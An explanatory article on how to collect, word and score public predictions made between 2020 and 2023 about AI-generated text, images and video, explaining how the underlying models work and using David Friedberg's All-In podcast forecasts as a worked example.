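# Scoring public predictions from 2020 to 2023 about AI-generated text, images and video

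## What AI could write, draw and film between 2020 and 2023

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures or video from a written request, called a prompt. In the spring of 2020, the best system could write a short news story that readers struggled to tell from a real one, but no program could draw a convincing picture of whatever a caption described. By the end of 2023, the public could get a fluent essay or a near-photographic image on request. AI-generated video was still much less convincing, because clips were short and the faces and objects in them changed shape.

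Between 2020 and 2023, company founders, AI researchers, journalists, artists and members of forecasting websites publicly predicted machine-written bestsellers, the end of illustration as a trade, films made from a single sentence, or an early halt to all such developments. As of December 2026, enough time has passed to check many of these predictions.

A fair score depends on what the forecaster could have known at the time. Someone might have predicted in February 2022 that software would not soon turn captions into photographs. The picture generator OpenAI had shown by then made images only 256 pixels square, so the prediction was more reasonable than the pictures OpenAI published two months later make it look. The same prediction made in September 2022 deserves a lower score, because by then anyone with a good graphics card could download a program that came close to doing this.

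### How the three kinds of system work

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which works this way. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates a probability for every token that might follow the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

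GPT-3 generated text one token at a time, with no separate step for checking facts or planning an ending. Its training gave every token equal weight, so it did not penalize a wrong date more heavily than a clumsy adverb. The model could also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 English words, so it would have lost access to the opening of a novel long before the second chapter. Brown and colleagues reported that its longer samples repeated and contradicted themselves and lost coherence.

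The same procedure let GPT-3 do many different tasks. A user could describe a task in the prompt, add a few worked examples, and get a translation or a corrected sentence without retraining the model. This made forecasting harder, because even a model's developers did not have a full list of what it could do. *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI's announcement of its first system for making pictures from captions, reports that the system could also transform one image into another on instruction, an ability its developers had not anticipated.

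The first DALL-E generated images much as GPT-3 generated text, one token at a time. It treated an image as a 32-by-32 grid of tokens, each from a vocabulary of 8,192 visual codes, and produced these 1,024 tokens after the caption. By 2022 the leading image systems had switched to another method, diffusion.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, describe the method in their paper on Imagen, Google's system. Training starts with a picture x and its caption c. The software mixes in random noise ε to get αx + σε, where α and σ set the proportions, and the network has to recover the original from the mixture and the caption. Its penalty is the squared difference between its attempt and the real picture:

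‖x̂(αx + σε, c) − x‖²

Imagen is a model trained to remove every level of noise from roughly 860 million captioned images. To draw something new, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains.

The caption steers each of those steps. The network estimates the noise, ε, twice, once with the caption and once without, and the software combines the two estimates as w·ε(with caption) + (1 − w)·ε(without). When w is greater than 1, the combined estimate lies beyond the captioned one, further from the uncaptioned one. Raising w makes the picture match the caption more closely, but too high a value produces garish, unnatural colours.

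Generating large images directly takes a lot of computation, so both Imagen and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's second picture system, drew an image of 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarged it with two further networks. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) suspected that this was why DALL-E 2 gave poor detail in crowded scenes such as Times Square. They expected a larger starting image to help, though it would require more computation. They also suspected that the system garbled lettering because it received captions as tokens, which hide the spelling of words. A reader of that paper in April 2022 had decent grounds to think that some of the most mocked faults were engineering problems, and that at least one already had a possible remedy.

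Stable Diffusion, which put image generation on home computers, runs its noise-removal steps on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end. According to *JVID* (2024), this drastically reduces the memory needed to train the model and generate images.

A video is a sequence of images, so an image generator could in principle make one by running once per frame, but the frames would not be consistent with each other. *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's text-to-video system, explains that before the network has learned anything about motion, it produces a set of different images that each match the caption but have no continuity between them. For example, a prompt for a running dog would produce sixteen images, each showing a different dog.

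Keeping the frames consistent means relating them to one another, which takes a lot of computation. These networks use attention, an operation that compares every piece of the input with every other piece, so twice as many pieces need four times as many comparisons. Singer and colleagues found that full attention across space and time needed too much memory to be feasible. They approximated it by first comparing pieces within each frame and then comparing frames with each other. Their final enlargement stage had to process each frame separately, so they started every frame from the same noise to reduce flicker. In *HiStream*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) still blamed this quadratic growth in computation for making high-resolution video impractical to generate.

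Good training video was also scarce. *Phenaki* (Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues, 2022), the paper on a Google video system, compared collections of billions of captioned images with a typical video collection of about 10 million clips. Make-A-Video and Phenaki both made up for the shortage with still images, but this caused problems for each. Make-A-Video learned what things look like from captioned images and how they move from uncaptioned footage, so it could not connect words with anything that only motion reveals, such as whether a hand waves left to right or right to left. When images made up half of Phenaki's training data, it matched captions to still images better, but its score on a standard measure of video quality, on which lower is better, worsened from 169 to 240.

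A forecaster in autumn 2022 could have read these papers as evidence for either fast or slow progress in video. Video generation depended on still images, so every advance in image generation would carry over to it. But because of memory limits and the shortage of clips, forecasters could not simply assume that video would follow the same timetable as images a year later.

### The releases in order

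The dates below are those of the developers' own papers and announcements, apart from the hobbyist clips of March 2023.

| Date | System | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Write a short news article that passed for human work | Keep a long passage coherent |
| January 5, 2021 | DALL-E (OpenAI) | Draw small pictures of things that do not exist | Keep several colours with the right objects |
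| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Make realistic images 1,024 pixels square | Spell the words on a sign |
| May 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Beat real photographs for realism in about 39 percent of comparisons | Draw people as convincingly as other subjects |
| August 22, 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI and partners) | Run on a privately owned computer | Depict dependably what the user had in mind |
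| September 2022 | Make-A-Video (Meta) | Turn a sentence into a clip of 76 frames | Tell a story in several scenes |
| October 2022 | Phenaki (Google) | Continue a video for minutes through a series of prompts | Change subject cleanly: a teddy bear melts into a panda |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Hold a conversation and answer follow-up questions | Avoid fluent answers that were false |
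| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Score around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam | Stop inventing facts |
| March 2023 | Hobbyist clips made with ModelScope, an open model | Show a recognisable Will Smith eating spaghetti | Hold his face, or the spaghetti, steady |
| October 2023 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | Follow captions more closely than DALL-E 2 | Render lettering reliably |

The GPT-3 entry relies on a test in which Brown and colleagues showed news articles of about 500 words to around 80 people in the United States. They correctly identified whether a person or the model had written an article 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, accuracy was 88 percent. The finding applies to news articles of that length, judged by readers who had only the text. Citing it in 2020 as proof that AI would soon write novels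 went far beyond what was tested.

Published samples also need careful interpretation. For each caption on its January 2021 DALL-E page, OpenAI generated 512 pictures and showed only the 32, or one in sixteen, that another program, CLIP, ranked as the best match.

DALL·E 2 was a large improvement on the first DALL·E, more so in realism than in matching captions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, evaluators who compared the two systems preferred the newer one for realism 88.8 percent of the time and for caption matching 71.7 percent of the time. Compositionality, which means getting the relations in a sentence right as well as the objects, remained the weakness that sceptics criticised most.

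DALL-E 2 is also hard to assign a single release date, because OpenAI widened access in stages. It opened a preview to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022. On May 18, Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, announced that the company would admit up to 1,000 people a week. On July 20, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) promised invitations to a million people on the waiting list, and in September the company dropped the list. Whether a prediction that "the public" would have such a tool by summer 2022 came true depends on which of these events counts as the release.

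Dates on developers' own pages need checking. The timeline at the end of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) now dates the first DALL-E to December 2020 and DALL-E 2 to March 2022. An archived copy of the page gives January 2021 and April 2022, and the January date matches the date on the original DALL-E announcement. A one-month difference rarely changes the verdict on a prediction, but it can when the deadline is the end of a year.

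Google released neither the code for Imagen nor a public demonstration. Saharia and colleagues cited the risk of misuse and the social stereotypes in the training data. Outsiders could judge the system only by what Google published. Anyone who inferred from this caution that the technology would stay inside large companies was proved wrong about three months later, when Stable Diffusion was released. Stability AI's *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion* dates the release to August 22, 2022. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* states that the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory and had a licence that allowed commercial use. Within a week, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) pointed out in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the developers had released the whole thing, so people could run it on their own machines.

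Text-to-video research began years before the papers of autumn 2022 drew wide attention. Singer and colleagues trace it back to 2017, when systems could animate moving digits or a few specific human actions. *Video Diffusion Models* reported first results with the diffusion method in April 2022.

The delay between a model's training and its public release matters most for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) launched it as a free research preview and disclosed that the underlying model came from a series that had finished training in early 2022. The company's staff may therefore have known for months about abilities that outside forecasters were still guessing at. To make the model conversational, OpenAI had human trainers rank alternative answers, then tuned it towards the ones they preferred. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) warned that January that ChatGPT, like earlier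 models, still had no way to judge accuracy.

### The forecasters and their errors

Gary Marcus's essay *Horse rides astronaut*, from the spring of 2022, covers both enthusiastic and sceptical reactions to DALL-E 2. Marcus recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model and within the hour wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning software with the full breadth of human ability, was going to be "wild". Prafulla Dhariwal, a researcher on the project, called such models a crucial step towards general intelligence. Technology Review ran a headline about a milestone in making sense of the world. Marcus, a sceptic and a cognitive psychologist by training, thought all three had mistaken striking pictures for understanding.

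These people had different things at stake. Founders and laboratory researchers knew the most about unreleased systems but also had products and research programmes to promote. Journalists wrote in the first days after a launch, often from selected samples. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* described the second DALL-E as a radical leap forward while it was still in private testing. Artists were judging a threat to their own income. Other predictions come from surveys of AI researchers, from platforms such as Metaculus, where members assign probabilities to precisely worded questions, and from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-term questions. Metaculus members and superforecasters gave numerical predictions, so their errors are the easiest to identify.

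A prediction is too bullish if it places a milestone (an achievement whose date can be looked up) earlier than it happened, or expresses more confidence in it than events justified. Suppose a viewer of Phenaki's clips in October 2022 had given a 90 percent chance to a convincing feature-length film from a single prompt by the end of 2023. That forecast would have been too bullish, because no such film appeared. A prediction is too bearish if it errs the other way. Someone who said in June 2022 that nobody would run an image generator of this class at home before 2025 was too bearish by more than two years. Neither term indicates whether the forecaster liked the technology, so an illustrator who dreaded these systems and expected them to put illustrators out of work within twelve months was making a bullish forecast.

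In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that simply enlarging text predictors was "likely to hit limits", and that developers would probably have to add something else, such as learning from human judgements or training on images. The prediction about additions has held up well, since ChatGPT depended on human rankings and GPT-4 could process pictures. There is little to score in the prediction about limits because it includes neither a specific limit nor a date.

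A consequence prediction concerns what people, markets or institutions will do because of an ability. The same paper contains one, a suspicion that language models would "eventually" become consistent and steerable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors. A claim like this can fail even when the technology arrives on time, because criminals may be content with the methods they already have. It can also come true early if a crude tool is good enough for the purpose. One person can therefore underestimate what a machine will draw and overestimate how many illustrators it will put out of work, so the two claims need separate entries and scores.

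## Collecting predictions and wording them so they can be checked

A prediction record is one entry in a collection of forecasts. It lists who made the forecast, when, their exact words, the deadline and the stated confidence. To build a collection, a researcher sets a search rule, finds the original text of each claim, fills in the record, splits claims that contain several predictions, and rewrites each part as a statement with a deadline and a threshold. The researcher looks up the outcomes last, because anyone who already knows them will find it hard to avoid wording a vague claim so that it comes out right or wrong.

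### Fixing the search rule

The search rule lists the people, publications and dates to cover, and defines what counts as a prediction. Without it, famous mistakes take up too much of the collection, because people enjoy repeating them. Suppose a group made 100 forecasts and 20 were wrong. A researcher who relies on memory and on articles about bad predictions might find half of the wrong forecasts but only a tenth of the right ones. The collection would then hold ten wrong forecasts and eight right ones, and the group's error rate would appear to be 56 percent instead of 20 percent.

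The remedy is to choose a source in advance and take every relevant prediction in it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks committed himself to a fixed set on January 1, 2018, when he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. He could not have quietly dropped the embarrassing ones from his fifth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). He was still grading his own work, though, as are the investors who write the annual State of AI Report when they score their earlier predictions.

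*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) applies the same idea to a single text, a year-by-year scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The evaluator set out to note every meaningful claim about 2022, 2023 and 2024, and judged 19 of 35 to be totally correct. A language model given the same text found two predictions the evaluator had overlooked, one of them in a passage where Kokotajlo used the word "predict". But the model skipped several passages, merged separate claims, and attached the year 2030 to a remark about Taiwan that belonged to 2024. Two people reading independently would catch many such errors. Grading the scenario line by line may also be unfair, because it treats each line as a firm forecast when Kokotajlo offered the scenario as one way things might go.

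Collecting every prediction from a source can also produce far too many. All-In Predictions' *Friedberg* (2025) is a page on a website that extracts and grades claims from the technology podcast *All-In*. It lists 580 predictions by the investor David Friedberg, one of the hosts, on subjects that include California taxes and light-based computers. The search rule therefore needs to specify a subject, such as generated text, images or video and their social effects, as well as a source. It also needs to keep a weekly podcaster from outweighing an illustrator who wrote one essay, most simply by averaging each person's results before comparing groups.

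### Finding the original words

Predictions tend to lose their hedges when people paraphrase them. In January 2023 Jason Calacanis, another *All-In* host, said that in three to five years "maybe you could run" a company like Twitter with 98 percent fewer people. All-In Predictions paraphrased him as saying that AI and automation "will make it feasible". In a discussion that probably comes from the episode of January 6, 2023, Friedberg said that "we could see" the first AI-written symphony and published novel, and "maybe" short films and interactive games. All-In Predictions (2025) reworded this as a claim that generative media would reach that point in 2023, and marked it right. Friedberg's original statement should get neither credit nor blame, because saying that something could happen can't be wrong.

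Whether a prediction can be scored depends partly on the question that prompted it. Fordham University reports a conference speech in which the investor Josh Wolfe quoted the unnamed head of a major film company, who predicted a full cinematic feature with no actors, cinematography, lighting or sets within two to three years. The prediction has a deadline, but Wolfe had asked for the "craziest thing you can imagine", so the answer was not a best guess. The speaker is also anonymous and the quote is second-hand, so the claim should not count towards anyone's score.

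Checking the original source also reveals repeated predictions. All-In Predictions lists Friedberg's fullest statement about AI media twice, once on the episode's page and once on its own page. It also lists the hedged version and a vaguer remark about personalised films and games. A program that copied the website would count Friedberg's view of AI entertainment four times. A sensible rule is to keep one record per person per milestone, using the most specific wording and listing the other occasions underneath. If the person later changes the date, threshold or confidence, that is a new forecast and gets a new record.

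Predictions repeated by other people are harder to handle. If a hundred columnists repeat a founder's forecast, each has endorsed it and can have their own record, but they have not made a hundred independent judgements. The researcher should name the common source in each record and report the number of distinct claims alongside the number of people.

### Filling in the record

The table shows the fields, filled in for Friedberg's claim about a novel. The "level of achievement" field records whether a milestone requires that someone show it once, that a system do it reliably, that the public be able to use it, or that audiences and buyers accept it. The "kind of prediction" field separates consequence predictions from capability predictions, which are about what a system will be able to produce.

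| Field | Entry for the novel claim |
|---|---|
| Speaker and interest | David Friedberg, technology investor |
| Date and place | January 13, 2023, *All-In*, episode 111 |
| Exact words | "I think it happens this year" |
| Question or context | He had just asked when a major publisher would release the first AI novel |
| Source of the wording | Excerpt on All-In Predictions, to be checked against the recording |
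| Kind of prediction | Consequence: a publisher has to decide to release the book |
| Level of achievement | Accepted by a buyer |
| Deadline | December 31, 2023 |
| Stated confidence | "I think"; no number |
| Conditions | None |
| What existed already | ChatGPT, six weeks old; no model that stayed coherent at book length |
| Repeats | A hedged version, probably one week earlier |
| Verdict, evidence and date of verdict | Blank until the wording is final |

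Some of these fields are easy to fill with guesses. A researcher who wants to turn "I think" into a number, such as 70 percent, should add the number separately and label it as an estimate. The conditions field is for claims like one from the same episode, that a legal model would become practically perfect if a team of junior lawyers trained it for a year. That prediction has not failed if nobody runs the training.

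The field for what already existed when a prediction was made helps scorers avoid giving credit for predicting it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* rates each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. It is much easier to rate difficulty honestly from a note of what was known at the time than from memory years later.

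### Splitting compound claims

People often make several predictions in one statement. In *10 Predictions for the 2020s*, Danco (2025) reviewed his own forecasts for the decade and found that one of them contained two separate claims. The claim that AI would need enormous amounts of computing and capital had roughly come true but the other had not, and a single verdict would have hidden that difference.

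Bundles are also unfair to the forecaster. Someone who gives four independent events a 70 percent chance each should expect all four to happen only 24 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If graded as one prediction, the bundle will usually fail, even if the forecaster judged every part well. Graders may also be tempted to err the other way and call the bundle right "in spirit" because two or three parts came close.

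A researcher can split a prediction when one part could come true without the other. Kokotajlo wrote in one sentence that the largest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a whole year to train and use a significant share of the chips made by Nvidia. Each of these four claims could fail alone, so each needs its own verdict. The researcher can give each claim a quarter of the usual weight so that the sentence doesn't count four times as much as somebody else's single claim.

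### Setting the deadline and the threshold

Some published predictions have no threshold. Nieman Lab's *AI made this prediction*, a forecast for journalism in 2023, said that "some (not all) journalists" would build careers on using AI well. One such journalist would make this true, and there were surely some already. The hosts of Newcomer's *AI Predicts Its Own Rise (and Fall)* later graded a ChatGPT prediction that does have a threshold. ChatGPT gave a 30 percent probability that, by the end of the year, AI would generate at least half of the news articles from one major outlet, which leaves only "major" to be defined.

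Listing what will not count helps make a prediction checkable. The prediction market question *Can a robot write a symphony?* was about whether AI would reliably write good classical symphonies before 2025. Its author accepted human performances from AI-produced sheet music, but excluded one-off publicity events and pieces that a person had assembled from the best fragments. The author planned to sample ten symphonies from the most promising system and listen to them alongside lesser-known 19th-century works. The result depends on one person's judgement of the music, but traders knew that before they bet.

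The evidence must also still be available at the deadline. In September 2021 Friedberg predicted that between 6 and 10 percent of the votes on an episode's YouTube page would be negative. The forecast was precise, but All-In Predictions could not grade it because YouTube hid its dislike counts later that year. Researchers should save the relevant figures while they are available and name a substitute.

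Institutions can also change their rules. According to Rick on Theater (2026), the Academy Awards now admit only acting roles that humans performed and screenplays that humans wrote entirely. A forecast that an AI-written screenplay would win an Oscar would now fail because of the entry rules, however good the script was. If the record names the level of achievement predicted, readers can see that this failure is little evidence of how well AI writes.

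### Undated claims, "never" claims and claims about the present

Friedberg also said that "in some period of time" everyone would have a film or game generated for them personally. All-In Predictions lists this with no deadline because he gave none, so the prediction can come true but can never be marked wrong.

"Never" claims have the opposite problem to undated promises, which can be confirmed but not refuted. One counterexample refutes a "never" claim, but no amount of waiting confirms it. If a researcher scores only the settled claims, enthusiasts who avoided dates will always appear right and sceptics who said "never" will always appear wrong, however fast or slow the technology develops.

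"AI will never write a good novel" implies that AI will not write one by the end of 2023 or by the end of 2025. A researcher can score the claim at each of those dates and give the sceptic credit for the years in which it held. A prediction that AI will write one "some day" implies nothing about 2025, so undated promises like this should stay in the collection but out of the main score. Researchers can score them against a default deadline, such as five years, if they chose it before looking at outcomes. Those results belong in a separate table because the speaker never agreed to the deadline.

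The threshold matters especially for "never" claims. If nobody has defined a good novel, a sceptic who says AI will never write one can reject every candidate, and an opponent can claim that one carefully chosen chapter disproves the prediction.

Present-tense criticism is the most disputed category. "It does not understand" describes a system on the day of writing, and remains true of that version even if the developers fix the fault a year later. It becomes a prediction only if the author says the fault will last, for example by claiming that larger models of the same type will share it. This distinction determines whether many of Gary Marcus's remarks on DALL-E 2 and Imagen count as predictions.

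There are good reasons to leave out all other statements in the present tense. A scorer who adds "and it never will" to one of them is grading a forecast that nobody made. Words like "understand" have no agreed test, so the verdict would mostly reflect the scorer's own definition. Scoring these statements would also punish accurate reporting, because a reviewer who correctly described a fault in April would lose points when somebody repaired it in October.

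One reason to include claims about present faults is that readers may treat them as forecasts. An illustrator who reads that a picture generator has a fundamental flaw may well decide not to change careers, and the writer can foresee that. Leaving these claims out could also distort the comparison between groups. If sceptics mostly write about present faults and enthusiasts mostly write about the future, a collection of explicit forecasts will include many of the enthusiasts' mistakes but few of the sceptics'.

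Statements that only describe a current limit should not be scored, because counting a description as a forecast seems worse than leaving out a real forecast. For borderline phrases such as "inherent" or "no amount of data", two readers who have not seen the outcomes can decide separately whether the author meant the limit to last. The researcher can then publish the results with and without the disputed entries, and should tell readers if the ranking of the groups changes.

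### David Friedberg's predictions of January 2023

Friedberg's fullest statement comes from the *All-In* episode of January 13, 2023, *Microsoft to invest $10B in OpenAI, generative AI hype, America's over-classification problem*. The show notes list the AI discussion from 29:22 to 1:09:57. The verdicts below depend on an excerpt in All-In Predictions that has cuts in it, so anyone entering the claims in a collection should listen to that part of the episode.

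According to the summary on All-In Predictions, Friedberg predicted an AI novel in 2023, an AI symphony and a widely watched AI film at around the same time, and games made on request within three or four years. In November 2025, the website gave all four predictions a single rating of "inconclusive" because the time for the games had not run out, although the deadline for the novel had passed almost two years earlier. Its explanation called the novel prediction "partially but ambiguously fulfilled", but the rating does not show this. The summary also differs from the excerpt, in which Friedberg dated only the novel. He asked when the symphony and the film would arrive but did not answer, and he said of the games, "I don't think that's happening for the next 3 or 4 years."

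The claim about a novel needs definitions of "major publisher" and "AI novel". A checkable version is that one of the five largest English-language trade publishers, or a firm of similar size elsewhere, releases a novel of at least 40,000 words between January 13 and December 31, 2023, and the author or publisher acknowledges that most of the text came from a language model.

The best candidate is *Death of an Author*, which Stephen Marche released in May 2023 under the name Aidan Marchine. Marche estimated that AI wrote about 95 percent of it. He told The Creative Penn (2023) that he had used three AI tools, including ChatGPT, and had no great technical skill. The publisher, Pushkin Industries, was mainly a podcast and audiobook company, and on its own podcast it called the book a "short novel" that it had published in audio form. The book would satisfy a prediction about a professional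 publisher. But Friedberg specified a "major" publisher, which Pushkin is not, so the prediction was wrong and too bullish.

Large publishers were still wary three years later. Author Media (2026) reports that Hachette pulled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* from US publication after online allegations of AI use and an internal review. Ballard denies using AI herself and is suing. She alleges that her editor introduced it without her knowledge, according to Author Media's *Author Update* (2026). Simon & Schuster went ahead with another suspected novel, H.M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth*, and both author and publisher deny that AI wrote it. These disputes show a weakness in the checkable version of the prediction. A large house could have published a mostly machine-written novel in 2023 without admitting it or even knowing, and that novel would not count. Without the acknowledgement requirement,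 the verdict would depend on AI-detection software, whose scores are part of the *Daggermouth* dispute.

The symphony question has no date, so it cannot be scored. It also concerned something that had partly happened. According to WILL, the Chinese company Huawei set out in 2019 to complete Schubert's Unfinished Symphony with AI. The Week's *Beethoven’s unfinished symphony finished by AI* describes how composers, musicologists and computer scientists built a complete piece from the few sketches Beethoven left for a tenth symphony. The Beethoven Orchestra Bonn premiered it in 2021.

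A stricter statement would require a major orchestra to perform a full-length, original symphony whose notes came mainly from software. The 2023 performances would not meet it. In September the San Francisco Symphony used AI-generated images and lyrics, but The Stanford Daily's *Generative AI pales against human artistry at SF Symphony* (2023) reports that these accompanied works by human composers such as Strauss and Mahler. In November Spain's RTVE Symphony Orchestra played two AI compositions, one of them exactly as the software produced it, but both were short. All-In Predictions nevertheless calls this part of the bundle "clearly right".

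The film question also has no date, and it sets four conditions: the screenplay is AI-generated, the pictures are AI-generated, the film is in 3D, and "we all watch" it. A checkable version could replace the last condition with ten million viewers. *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict* (2024), an 87-minute animated feature made with AI tools throughout, comes closest to meeting the production conditions, but it is drawn in a flat anime style, and its availability on Amazon Prime Video doesn't show that many people watched it. *About a Hero*, the subject of Voices of VR's *“About a Hero” Doc Written by AI Trained on Werner Herzog Corpus*, has an AI-written script and opened the documentary festival IDFA, but it mixes re-enactment with interviews of real people.

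None of these films meets all four conditions, so the record should list the milestone as unmet by these candidates and leave Friedberg's score unchanged. Audiences may not object to such films. Prof G Media cites a 2024 study in which people identified AI-generated video only about 57 percent of the time. But people who can't identify a clip as AI-generated won't necessarily choose to watch an AI-generated feature.

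In his remark about games, Friedberg forecast a delay of at least three years, and perhaps four. The checkable version is that before January 13, 2026, no consumer product would let a person who cannot program describe a video game in ordinary words and play the result. On this wording he was too pessimistic, because by November 2025 All-In Predictions listed several such products, at least for simple games. Users of one, Rosebud AI, typed a description and received graphics, characters and a game world, and some showed off games they had made in minutes.

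The excerpt doesn't say how polished the games must be, only that "we all get to make our own". He might reply that he had much better games in mind than those of 2025, when the tools mostly made two-dimensional games from templates or needed repeated prompting and manual correction. If the threshold is a game as polished as a commercial studio's, evidence from November 2025 cannot settle the forecast, and its four-year version runs until January 13, 2027. The website's summary changed his "not for" to "within", and under that wording the same simple games would make his forecast correct.

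## Deciding what happened and computing a score

Friedberg's forecast about video games was wrong if simple games count, and is still undecided if the games have to match a commercial studio's. Many predictions about generated media depend on a similar choice, so a judge has to decide what level of achievement counts before checking whether and when it was reached. A formula can score the forecast against the outcome only after that.

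### Four levels of achievement

The four levels in the prediction record have different requirements. "Shown once" allows any amount of help and selection, while "done reliably" requires success on most attempts. "Open to the public" requires only that ordinary people can use the system, and "accepted by audiences and buyers" requires that people choose to watch, read or pay for the result. A system can meet these levels out of order, because a company may give millions of people a tool that is still unreliable.

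Suppose someone said in early 2023 that AI would be making films by the end of that summer.

| Level | By September 1, 2023 | By December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown once | Yes | Yes |
| Done reliably | No | Doubtful |
| Open to the public | Yes, for short clips | Yes |
| Accepted by audiences and buyers | No | Yes for buyers, unclear for audiences |

Most of the evidence for 2023 comes from a question posed by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme in which several thousand people gave probabilities for future events. The background note to the question, *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix*, mentions an AI film that had won a jury award in Cannes and text-to-video tools that were reaching the general public. A lenient judge could therefore mark the forecast right on two levels. It fails on reliability, because hobbyist clips from spring 2023 could not keep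 a face steady.

Reliability was still doubtful three years later. In *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, Dean (2026) reports that the director Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours on the short film *Catacombs*. Even at three seconds each, the 3,229 shots would run for more than two and a half hours, so he must have discarded most of them.

Acceptance of AI-generated films and series came last. A 90-minute AI film, *Hell Grind*, premiered in London in June 2026. In *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in two weeks*, Barlow (2026) concluded that Hollywood could stop panicking for now. *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back* (Barmack, 2026) reports that by late October Prime Video was streaming *Castle Walls*, a two-episode Turkish melodrama, alongside its conventional series. *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (CBS News, 2026) covers *Gods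 Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction feature with entirely AI-generated images that opened in a Los Angeles cinema. A streaming service and a cinema have therefore accepted such work, but a release does not show how many people wanted to see it.

Even the date of acceptance is debatable. *DreadClub*, the AI-made anime feature from 2024, was already available on Prime Video. A judge who counts any film viewers can find on the service would choose 2024, but 2026 is the better answer if Amazon must release the work as part of its own programming.

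### Writing the rule and choosing the judges

RAND asked whether any of six streaming services would release an AI-generated film or episode at least 20 minutes long before September 1, 2023. Ordinary footage fed into an AI generator would count, as would a series of still images made by text-to-video software. A conventional film with AI backgrounds, a few AI scenes or a script by ChatGPT would not count. To decide whether AI had generated the film, the judges would use its credits, statements by its makers or reputable news reports.

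RAND's question doesn't specify how large a share of the work AI must contribute. Barmack describes *Castle Walls* as made "with AI doing much of the visual work", so if the series had appeared in August 2023, somebody would have had to decide whether "much" was enough. Writing the rule in advance can't remove all such decisions, but it leaves far less room to choose a rule that produces the preferred answer.

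Someone other than the forecaster should decide whether a forecast came true. The inventor Ray Kurzweil assessed his own forecasts for 2009 and counted 102 of 108 as correct, or 127 of 147 on another count. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) gave outsiders 172 statements from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers judged the statement true or weakly true in 42 percent of their assessments, and a second group of volunteers did so in only 30 percent. The lists differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, and the outsiders may have misread Kurzweil or not known about recent products, but these reasons can hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points between his scores and theirs. The two outside groups also differed by 12 points, which shows that independent judges disagree with each other too.

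Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff forecast the results of their own grants, warned that staff who grade themselves might inflate their scores without noticing, by choosing events that are easy to predict or by settling ambiguous cases in their own favour. Bringing in specialists can partly remedy this. When Brundage, an AI policy researcher, graded forecasts he had made in 2017, he found that he had forgotten to specify how to measure some results on Atari games, so he asked Marc Bellemare, an expert on that subject, to help.

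At least two people who made none of the predictions in a collection should judge each one independently, preferably without seeing the speaker's name. They also need written instructions, even on small matters. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to judge only accuracy, however trivial the prediction. It also explained that a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" should count as false or weakly false, while "around 2018" would be true or weakly true.

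If the two judges disagree, a third can decide, and the researcher should publish the split. A well-known bet on image generators, for example, led to a dispute over whether the pictures met the terms. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to a disputed event gets an excellent score if the third judge decides it happened and a terrible one otherwise. If many verdicts are close, the researcher can compute the group scores twice, first with every split decision going to one side and then with every one going to the other.

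### Scoring a probability

The Brier score for one yes-or-no forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance to an AI novel from a major publisher in 2023 would score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A doubter who gave it 20 percent would score 0.04. Answering 50 percent to everything always produces 0.25.

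Some writers use a version of the Brier score that adds the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no", which doubles the score. In an example from Honner (2023), *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, a 70 percent forecast of rain on a day that stays dry scores 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, compared with 0.49 on the single-square version. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which version each author used. All the Brier scores below use the single-square version.

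Brier scores are also hard to interpret because they use squared errors. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1. On their scale, perfect foresight gets 100 percent and always answering 50 percent gets 50 percent. Superforecasters on their test had a Brier score of 0.086, which converts to 70.6 percent. The scale measures how far the probabilities were from the outcomes, not how often the forecasters were right.

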